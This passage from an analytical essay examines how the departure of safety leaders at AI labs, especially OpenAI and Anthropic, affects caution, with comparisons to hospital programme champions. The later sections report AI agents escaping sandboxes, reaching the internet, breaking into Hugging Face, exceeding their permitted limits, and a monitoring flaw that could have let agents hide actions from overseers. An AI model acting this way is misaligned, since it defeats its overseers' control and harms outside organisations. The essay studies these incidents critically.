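But anyone can submit a scientific paper, whereas a junior researcher at an AI lab may not know that a launch meeting is taking place. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* includes suggestive evidence that fewer outsiders entered a field if its researchers formed a tight-knit group, or if the star's main collaborators could limit access to funding or journals. An AI lab looks more like these fields that were harder for outsiders to enter.

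The newcomers mostly didn't build on the star's work, so a field can recover while the star's own project ends. If Ana spent two years asking for better biology tests, a new colleague's enthusiasm for cybersecurity might be valuable but wouldn't replace her efforts. The recovery also took years, and the researchers warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure, let alone to companies.

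### Programs that lost their champions

Hospitals and clinics are a closer comparison in one respect, because a clinical champion, like a safety champion, has to keep an organization doing something that competes with more urgent business.

One example is the Hospital Elder Life Program, which tries to prevent delirium in older patients and keep them active. The Commonwealth Fund's *After Adoption* (2005) summarizes a study led by Elizabeth Bradley that followed 13 hospitals, ten of which were still running the program at the end. At the other three, doctors and nurse leaders who had strongly supported the program left, nobody replaced them, and the program closed within two to six months.

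However, these hospitals left the role empty, so they offer no evidence of what happens when an organization refills it. Bradley thought that either the original leaders or their replacements could keep the program going. The loss of a champion and the closure of a program may also share a cause. Six other hospitals closed the program between 2006 and 2011, generally after a financial crisis or restructuring that also removed champions and shifted attention to programs that brought in revenue.

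Programs to help people stop smoking had mixed results at agencies that serve homeless people, according to *Enablers and Inhibitors to Implementing Tobacco Cessation Interventions within Homeless-Serving Agencies*. After two agencies lost their champions, one program stalled for several months until the agency chose a new champion, and the other stopped altogether. A third agency withdrew because it had other priorities, so losing a champion is not the only reason a program can fail.

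A new arrival doesn't always help a program recover after its champion leaves. *Implementation of the BETTER 2 program* describes a chronic disease prevention program in which recruitment stalled after a doctor who had championed it left. In one small community, a new clinician's arrival didn't help to recruit patients. But the health worker running the program couldn't practise without a collaborating doctor, so any doctor's departure would have caused part of the damage by leaving a vacancy.

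Other programs survived because several people already shared the work. Staff at a psychiatric clinic had worried that their exercise program depended too much on a few enthusiasts. By the time of the interviews in *Getting psychiatry on the move*, ten people were involved and the routine was established. One participant remembered a very engaged colleague who had left, and said that "it still worked out".

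*Champions as catalysts for change* describes a primary care project in which a champion's successor knew less than the person who had left. Other champions helped the newcomer learn and kept the existing work going, though the change delayed new work. This is probably the closest case to Ben's, and it contradicts the strict form of the fourth premise. The delay might not matter much in a clinic, but in an AI lab it could last until after a launch. According to the same paper, turnover can help when the person leaving had been resisting change.

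Planning by the original champion also seems to help. *The Perils of a “My Work Here is Done” perspective* compared sites that were trying to improve stroke-prevention care, and the sites that kept improving were those where a champion had made plans for continuing the work. No other factor the researchers examined was both necessary and sufficient. At one site, the plans included giving a new nurse practitioner the job of tracking patients and checking that they got the right care.

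All this evidence is thin. Most of these studies rely on interviews at a handful of sites, and people may remember someone as a champion because the program succeeded. In *Accounting for variations in ART program sustainability outcomes in health facilities*, for instance, staff at Ugandan clinics that had sustained their HIV treatment programs mostly reported having a champion, while staff at the less successful clinics didn't. *Champions to enhance implementation of clinical and community-based interventions in cancer*, a review of champions in cancer care, found that 54% of studies had no data on the champion's effect and 74% described no efforts to sustain the work.

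A champion is probably easier to replace in a clinic than in an AI lab. Ten people can follow the same exercise program, and some hospitals won permanent funding for the elder program by showing administrators the hospital's own results. A safety champion seldom has such results to show, and often has no established routine for colleagues to take over.

Even so, the fourth premise is the weakest, because it holds only if no one else at the lab, and nothing else that influences its decisions, fills the gap. Other people sometimes do fill it, as happened in the scientific fields and the surviving clinics. The premise is more likely to hold at a lab where Ana was the only person who both understood the problem and could get the chief executive to listen, or where a reorganization has scattered her allies. The lab could partly check this before she leaves by sending someone else to make her case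 at the next launch meeting.

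## What happened when safety leaders changed at OpenAI and Anthropic

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI replaced the leaders of its main safety groups, in some cases more than once, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer post passed from one co-founder to another. These are real cases like Ana's resignation, but they are harder to interpret because OpenAI often changed the team along with its leader, and outsiders seldom know how much executives listened to the old leader or the new one.

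### Superalignment

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI pledged it 20% of its computing power, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

Sutskever and Leike both started with plenty of standing. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Leike was an executive and the head of alignment, the effort to make AI models pursue the goals their developers intend. But Sutskever almost certainly lost his standing with Sam Altman over a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying. He also lost his board seat after the board crisis, so he probably had much less influence in his last six months at OpenAI.

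Neither leader had a published power to stop a release. Their team's main asset, its claim on computing power, turned out to be weak. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. Such a promise gives a team little security if the people who made it also decide who uses the machines. OpenAI had already failed to meet the pledge while the two leaders, both famous researchers, were there to insist on it, so their departure can't have been the original reason.

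Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*.

John Schulman then led OpenAI's alignment work. He was also a co-founder and sat on the original SSC, so he may have had as much standing as his predecessors. But his role was smaller, without the separate team or its claim on computing power. He left for Anthropic in August, after about three months.

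Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that by August about 16 people were still working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work), down from about 30. He thought those who left had been "individually giving up".

This is one former employee's estimate, and some of these people left before Leike did. If it's roughly right, anyone who took over from Schulman would have had about half the colleagues to work with, which would have limited even a successor with excellent relationships.

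### Preparedness

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release. The Information called him a onetime ally of Altman. A former senior employee told Obsolete that, for a time, Mądry was the only person at OpenAI with both a safety job and any real power. This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for most safety leaders, although it comes from one anonymous source.

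In July 2024, OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning. The company told staff this was a bigger role, but someone who saw the announcement told The Information that it looked much less prominent. Mądry stayed at the company, so his colleagues could still ask him what a strange test result meant, but he no longer held the post that gave executives a reason to consult him.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day. He left the role after about eight months to become what he called an intern on a health care team. By then OpenAI had put all its safety governance under SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. Several teams shared testing and safeguards work.

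OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, about three weeks after Quiñonero Candela moved. The new version no longer counted persuasion among the dangers to track, and no longer had SAG send its reports to the board at the same time as to the company's leadership. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was "overall happy" with the update, but complained that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test models after training them to be better at dangerous tasks such as bioengineering.

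Other decisions that month also looked less cautious. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The Financial Times had reported a week earlier that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this wasn't a very fair description.

Quiñonero Candela's departure may not explain the looser rules, since the same spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the new framework. OpenAI also still showed some caution while the post was empty. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, as High in biology and added safeguards, though it said it lacked definite proof that the model had reached the threshold.

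In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) listed duties that included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. Under Appendix B, however, the company's leadership still made the final decision, so the new head would probably have had to persuade them.

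OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. He resembled Ben from the earlier example as closely as any of these people did, as an outsider with a respectable background who took over a vacant post. He held it for about five months, half the time Ben needed to catch up with Ana.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain.

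The two accounts agree on more than the denial suggests, and their disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains that senior people in existing teams now handle separate risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro moved to a narrower job on the implications of AI self-improvement.

TNW wrote that no single team held the whole picture any more. On OpenAI's account, Jain now puts the separate risks together, because all three leaders report to her. That could work well if she has time to read everything and the executives listen to her, but much depends on someone who had been in her own post for only a few weeks.

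In this case, OpenAI rearranged or removed the post but kept the people, unlike Ana's lab, which lost the person who held the post. Their knowledge and many of their relationships should have survived, which may help explain why OpenAI could still recognize a dangerous model in August.

### Safety Systems

Lilian Weng led OpenAI's Safety Systems group until 2024, when she left the company. She later joined Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up. Johannes Heidecke succeeded her. He had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, so he already knew the company, and he had two years as head to build trust. His work included the tests for dangerous capabilities, but no published document gave him the authority to stop a release.

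In July 2026, WIRED's Maxwell Zeff reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was reorganizing its safety teams. Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems. She reports to Mia Glaese, who had been head of alignment and has the new title of vice president of research and safety. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer.

Chen argued for integration in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles, so coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. He told WIRED that safety staff should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

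Critics reply that a safety team inside a research organization is less independent and less able to delay or block a product. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, mainly criticizes the reporting line. Jain's objections now go to Glaese and then to Chen, who is responsible for producing more capable models.

Both sides could be right, because in Aghion and Tirole's terms, the new structure may increase what safety staff know while reducing how often executives accept their advice. Suppose safety staff used to understand 50% of the decisions that executives couldn't judge for themselves, and executives accepted 80% of their advice on those, so safety staff controlled 40% of the decisions. If they now understand 70% but executives accept their advice only half the time, they control 35%. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would support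 Chen's view.

The effect of the change depends largely on Glaese. Because she has led alignment work, she may be better at getting Chen's attention than a separate head of safety would be, but she could also decide that an objection isn't worth passing on. The change may be less dramatic than it looks, since TNW counted it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

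Jain's position seems to have strengthened quickly. By August, OpenAI was calling her "our head of safety", without the word "interim". But several experienced colleagues left around the same time. Agarwal left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, and so did Joshua Achiam, who had spent nine years researching safety. A new leader in Jain's position could have fewer people to ask for help than Heidecke did, even if equally capable.

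### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Sam McCandlish held the RSO post for about a year, while Anthropic put the first version of its policy into practice. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan would take over. Both are co-founders, and Kaplan is also chief science officer, so the change brought no obvious loss of standing. The version of the policy that took effect that month gave the post a right of approval. Of the four successions, this one should worry Ana's supporters least.

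Anthropic weakened the policy anyway. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped that commitment, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported.

Kaplan probably still held the post at the time. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced another handover, though PC Gamer gave only his scientific title. He defended the change in public, telling Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

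Holden Karnofsky, who has written about AI risk for many years, also argued for the change. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky thought specific promises had been a mistake and preferred ambitious goals that the company could revise. So the people who pushed for and defended the weaker rule included a co-founder with a safety post and a prominent advocate of taking AI risk seriously.

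They may have been right. According to the policy, if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one might lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Someone who cares about safety could therefore conclude that pausing alone would increase the danger.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting the change openly. But he thinks the change broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. A pledge to pause only when competitors also pause has no effect if they keep going, which is when a lone pledge would matter most.

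Version 3.0 also added a roadmap of safety goals and a report on the overall risks of Anthropic's models, which the company publishes every three to six months. In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz lists "veto points" for major advances in capability, held by the CSO (presumably Kaplan, as chief science officer), the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that reading is correct, Kaplan kept a veto, but the policy no longer has the rule that specified when he had to use it.

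The roadmap has some practical effect. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, a method at least as good as all the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of its bug bounties. However, the company judged its own success, and a goal like this doesn't oblige it to hold back a model.

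On November 30, 2026, without any such obligation, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the decision himself.

This did not restore the old pledge, which had covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he thought the industry should slow down. Anthropic weakened its written rule and made a more cautious decision in the same year. Anyone who tracked only the policy would have missed the decision, and nobody outside Anthropic can hold it to a pause that depends on its chief executive's judgment.

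### Who had an office and who had standing

The cases can be sorted by whether the role included the authority to stop a release and whether there is public evidence that the person holding it had standing within the lab. Being a co-founder counts as evidence here, though colleagues don't necessarily listen to a co-founder.

| Evidence of standing | The post could stop a release | The post had no known power to stop one |
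|---|---|---|
| Co-founder, or colleagues describe influence | McCandlish, Kaplan | Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Mądry |
| Long service or senior rank only | Nobody | Weng, Quiñonero Candela, Heidecke, Jain, Achiam |
| Recently hired | Nobody | Scandinaro |

None of these cases put a relative stranger in a post with a veto, so it is hard to tell from them whether a formal power works by itself. Zico Kolter, who joined the SSC as its chair in 2024, comes closest, but he was a professor with a considerable reputation and a seat on OpenAI's board.

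Leike belongs in the top row because of his executive rank and his reputation among colleagues, but his complaints suggest that he didn't persuade OpenAI's leaders.

Achiam is the hardest to classify. For 16 months he led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which TNW describes as Superalignment's successor. When OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, it named him chief futurist. No published rule gives a chief futurist any say over a launch, so any influence he had must have come from his standing.

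The title could have been valuable if it kept him in the meetings where executives made decisions, but it may also have been a polite way to move him aside. He announced his departure about five months later, and nothing public shows whether executives asked for his advice in the meantime. Someone who has worked at a company for nine years usually knows many people there, but that doesn't prove he had relationships with the people who made the decisions.

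Losing people can also weaken a formal committee. The original SSC included five employees: Mądry, Weng, Schulman, the head of security Matt Knight and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Obsolete found that by April 2025, only Knight and Pachocki still had similar roles at OpenAI. The committee had meanwhile gained an outside chair, and Altman had stepped off it, which probably made it more independent. That may have made it better able to object to the company's plans, but the loss of employees may have made it worse at judging when to do so.

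### OpenAI's pauses after the July changes

If losing safety leaders makes a company reckless, OpenAI should have become less cautious after July 2026. Its most visible acts of restraint came in the following three months:

- In early August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because the model's cybersecurity capabilities might be Critical.
- On August 18, it said it had paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, Axios reported. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.
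- On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.
- By September 28, it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.
- On October 1, it resumed training.

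During the 11-day September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It calls the new arrangement an "offline world" in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

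OpenAI also said it hadn't found an easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. But outside reviewers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its safeguards for released products, but they hadn't checked this.

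OpenAI was under pressure at the time. Its agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and it eventually told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. House Democrats demanded answers, and Hugging Face's chief executive wanted the government to force AI companies to disclose such attacks. Forty-two state attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI over its advertising, its handling of user data and its internal policies. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in would have been difficult to explain to investors.

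### Three explanations

The record fits three accounts of the leadership changes' effects. The departures may have made the companies less cautious. Something else, such as competition, may have caused both the departures and the weaker policies. Or the departures may have made little difference.

Superalignment best supports the view that departures reduced caution. After its leaders left, OpenAI dissolved the team, which had a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power, and the wider group of researchers shrank. Mądry's move also fits this view. If he was the only safety leader with any power, replacing him with someone less influential would have mattered even though his successor got the same title.

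The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence about the effect of changing safety leaders than its timing suggests. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13, and WIRED had reported Heidecke's departure the day before it began. But Heidecke wasn't due to leave until the end of the month, and Scandinaro was still head of preparedness in June, when OpenAI's responders decided not to stop the evaluation. So experienced people held the relevant posts when the worst failure on record happened, though it isn't publicly known whether anyone consulted them.

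Heidecke had had two years to rebuild whatever was lost when Weng left. If he hadn't managed it by then, the problem was probably the post or the executives, though it could instead have been the departures of 2024.

Some of the later departures could make a lab less cautious by discouraging the remaining employees from discussing their concerns. OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of passing confidential information to an AI safety organization, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, but employees worried about a model may now be more careful about whom they talk to, especially if they don't know exactly what the three did.

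Pressure to move quickly is a common cause that explains more of the record than the departures do. OpenAI had failed to deliver the promised computing power before Sutskever and Leike left. Quiñonero Candela helped prepare a looser framework before he moved on. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment while Kaplan was apparently still in his post, and cited competition as a reason. Chen's memo also refers to faster training and shorter release cycles. In each case, this pressure could have weakened the policy or the post even if nobody had left.

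This account's weakness is that it's hard to prove wrong. Competition is always present, so it can explain a departure in May, a new policy in April and almost anything else. People also leave for ordinary reasons. One of Axios' sources described the summer's executive departures at OpenAI as an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders, though it isn't clear whether those leaders included anyone in safety.

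Even if departures and weaker safety work have a common cause, the departures can still weaken safety work further. If a safety champion resigns because competition has made executives impatient with her warnings, the next launch may still go worse without her. In the Superalignment case, there was probably both a common cause and a separate effect of the departures.

The pauses are the main evidence that the departures made little difference. They show that OpenAI could still stop training and hold back a model after losing Heidecke, Agarwal and Achiam, but little more, because almost any company would have done something after its agents attacked another business.

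Say an equally cautious lab would pause after such an incident 95% of the time, and a lab that had become less cautious would still pause 80% of the time. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should, after seeing a pause, put the chance that caution had fallen at

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) = 46%.

That is down only slightly from 50%. The figures are guesses, but the result doesn't change much as long as both kinds of lab would probably have paused.

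GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem before the model reached the public. Somebody had to run those tests, report an unwelcome result and persuade executives to give up a planned release. The August slowdown is similar, since it began with a finding about what Astra could do. TNW points out that OpenAI hasn't said who decided on the slowdown, so it could have been Jain, SAG, the SSC or Altman. Both decisions also came after July's attack, when a worried executive would have needed less persuading than usual.

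Even if the July departures did make little difference, that isn't necessarily reassuring. Like the restaurants with high turnover, OpenAI may have had less to lose by 2026 than in 2023.

Outsiders may also be taking over part of the work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. They don't depend on OpenAI for promotion, which might make them harder to ignore. But they have no long history with its engineers, so they may need as much time as Ben to learn whom to ask.

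Anthropic kept a co-founder as RSO while OpenAI changed one safety leader after another, yet both loosened their written policies and both held back models in the autumn of 2026. This suggests that competition and alarming incidents affected these decisions more than who held the safety posts. House Democrats had also written to Anthropic about rogue agents. But two companies provide only limited evidence, and Amodei was already arguing publicly for a slower pace, so he may not have needed a safety officer to persuade him to be cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers it inadequate.

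A common cause is therefore the most likely explanation for the weaker policies. The 2024 departures probably did some additional harm at OpenAI, at least to its research on controlling future systems. It's too early to judge the effect of the July 2026 departures. TNW suggested in August that the test would be whether OpenAI announced its next pause or someone else discovered it. OpenAI announced the September pause, which is to its credit. A harder test would be whether it accepted a costly delay in a month when no agent had escaped and no legislator was asking questions, but there have been few such months since Heidecke left.

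## Resignation as a source of influence

A safety champion whom executives ignore can threaten to quit. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) argued that people in an organization that is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to fix the problem (voice). Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and argue.

Exit often weakens the voice of those who stay. Hirschman thought voice was "fatally weakened" when an organization lost its most valuable members. In one of his examples, the parents who care most about teaching move their children from a public school to private schools, and the public school loses the people best able to explain what is wrong with it. An AI lab could lose its most worried researchers in the same way. But exit can also provoke voice, as it did in East Germany in 1989, when the number of people leaving encouraged those who stayed to protest.

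A public resignation combines what Hirschman called exit, leaving an organization, and voice, trying to change it by speaking up. He distinguished immigrants, who stop caring about the place they left, from émigrés, who fight it from outside. He thought that people who made a spectacle of leaving were closer to voice than those who left quietly.

### When a threat to leave works

Suppose Ana tells the chief executive that she will resign unless he delays a launch by two weeks. Her threat is stronger if she is hard to replace, if colleagues would follow her and if he believes her. Let D be the cost of the delay, L the cost of losing her, and p the amount by which he thinks a refusal would raise the chance that she leaves. He has a reason to agree if

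p × L > D.

Suppose losing Ana would harm the lab as much as a ten-week delay. He should then agree to the two-week delay if refusing would raise the chance of her leaving by more than 20 percentage points, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. If colleagues would leave with her and double the harm, the threshold falls to 10 points. But if losing her would do only as much harm as a one-week delay, even a certain resignation wouldn't justify the two-week delay.

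The formula leaves out his fear that giving in once will invite more threats. Because p is his estimate, a bluff can succeed if he believes it. If Ana's shares vest in two months, he may not believe she will go, and her threat can fail even if she means it. A job offer from another lab makes her threat more believable, though it may also tempt her to leave without arguing first.

The staff revolt of November 2023 met all three conditions, and OpenAI's directors gave way within days. There seems to be no public case of a safety champion getting a delay by threatening to resign, though a successful private threat might never become known.

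If Ana does resign, she can no longer threaten to, and she no longer attends the launch meeting. Any influence she has after that comes through people outside the lab or former colleagues who still listen to her.

### Four public departures

Four researchers who left OpenAI or Anthropic between 2024 and 2026 tried to use this kind of influence. The last column of the table lists later events, whether or not the departure contributed to them.

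| Who and when | Position | Complaint | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Head of alignment at OpenAI | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | OpenAI dissolved his team and more safety researchers left |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Safeguards lead at Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment the same month |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Researcher at Anthropic for four months | AI companies were "gambling with our lives" | Politicians responded within days, and two chief executives called for a slower pace |
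| David Robinson, October 2026 | Led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports | OpenAI still relied on trial and error | OpenAI said it was tightening security and monitoring |

Leike was the most prominent of the four, and his complaint that safety work had lost priority was specific enough that someone with access to OpenAI's records could check it, for instance by comparing the computing power his team got with what the company had promised. Fortune named eight safety researchers who left after Leike and Ilya Sutskever did, including John Schulman. Some may have left because Leike did, or they may all have had the same complaints.

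Sharma gave a more general warning. Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* reports that he had recently worked on how AI assistants might "make us less human", and that he left days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6. People online guessed that Anthropic had sacrificed safety to release products faster. When a warning isn't specific about what went wrong, readers tend to come up with their own accusations, which the company can't easily answer.

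Coxon's warning was also general. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). But he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make companies do so later. This may be a good reason to resign, but it doesn't give a regulator any specific conduct to investigate.

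Robinson's criticism was the easiest to check. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he discussed the research model that had reached the internet in September. According to Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, a monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically, as it should have. OpenAI can confirm or deny that, and can fix it. The next month it introduced Control Room, its system for stopping research jobs. However, OpenAI had disclosed the incident before Robinson wrote about it, so it already had a reason to act.

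Robinson's resignation therefore added few facts about the incident, but it added the judgment of someone who knew OpenAI's rules unusually well. He had spent three and a half years at the company, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. But he blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

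He wanted AI labs to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). He acknowledged that he was still working out how to put this into practice, according to C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*. The admission is fair, but it makes his proposal easier for executives to agree with and postpone.

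### An unknown researcher with 100 million views

Coxon's case is strong evidence that a researcher doesn't have to be famous for their resignation to get the most attention. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and few people outside the industry would have known his name. His post passed 100 million views within days, whereas Leike's had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

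Coxon did have some credentials, having worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving them up made his warning more believable, whereas a threat to leave would have been harder to believe while he was still waiting for them to vest. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

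Coxon also got support from people with more standing. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him publicly and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. That criticism is more specific than Coxon's own warning, since Anthropic could answer it by producing a plan. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

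So a person doesn't need to be well known to get public attention, but may still need people with standing to turn that attention into trust. It isn't clear how much of Coxon's audience had seen his colleagues' endorsements, or whether the post would have spread without them. A view also only means that the post appeared on someone's screen, and that person may have disagreed with it or scrolled past.

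Luck probably mattered too. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it, whatever the evidence. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience doesn't make him more likely to be right than Sharma.

The audience had also changed, as American opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. But 77% were worried about electricity prices, which is a different worry from extinction. Some people may have shared Coxon's post because they already disliked AI companies.

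### Did Coxon change the chief executives' minds?

Coxon posted his resignation on September 8. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a Labour MP in Britain had proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, though he may have started before Coxon resigned.

On September 12, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman backed him. A researcher with no formal power may have influenced both chief executives within four days, but the timing alone does not establish this.

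But Amodei had been moving toward this position for months. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic said in June the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt potentially dangerous AI work. In July, Amodei signed a public letter asking for ways to control the pace of AI development. By then, Altman had also called for an international watchdog for advanced AI.

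The same events may have influenced all three men. Coxon told Axios that recent cyber incidents at the labs had shown the danger, and the chief executives knew about those incidents too. Anthropic's staff may also have been discussing a slowdown before Coxon left, and that discussion could have contributed to both his resignation and Amodei's essay.

Coxon's post might still have affected when Amodei published his essay or how strongly he put his case. A dated draft would help settle this. If most of the essay existed on September 7, the post could only have changed the details. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to credit Coxon with much of the public attention in the days after his post, but not with the chief executives' position.

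### Signing a letter and staying

The letter that Amodei signed, Pacing the Frontier (2026), is an example of voice without exit. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies published it on July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research. It explains that, because of competition, no company or country wants to slow down alone.

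The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. People could sign it without accepting a particular view of the danger, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises as skilful drafting. Signatures had risen from 1,171 in one version to 1,224 a day after publication. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.

The moderate wording also made the letter easy for the companies to support, because an executive could sign it and launch a model soon after without contradicting it. According to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI responded that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to control its pace.

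Most employees who signed gave up much less than Coxon did by resigning. An Anthropic researcher took little risk by adding her name to a list that included her chief executive's. Her signature is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than a resignation, but more than a thousand signatures show that the worry is widespread, which one resignation can't do.

Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. This could help a champion who stays. If Ana's colleagues have all signed, she can raise the subject at a launch meeting without seeming to be the only one worried, and she still has her job and her access to the test results. But the letter gave her no new right to delay the launch, and the signatories didn't say what they would do if the government ignored them.

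### What critics outside a lab can't do

Former employees can sometimes spot a gap that other outsiders would miss. In November 2026, the three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired criticized its terms for outside evaluators. They hadn't chosen to leave, but their position was now much like Robinson's.

Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. According to Mowshowitz, all three researchers thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge and made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

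The terms support much of the researchers' complaint, though the researchers may resent the company that fired them. OpenAI doesn't give the evaluators access to Slack, where employees exchange messages, and limits whom they can talk to. METR's first assessment covers only one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed something broader. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four groups has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

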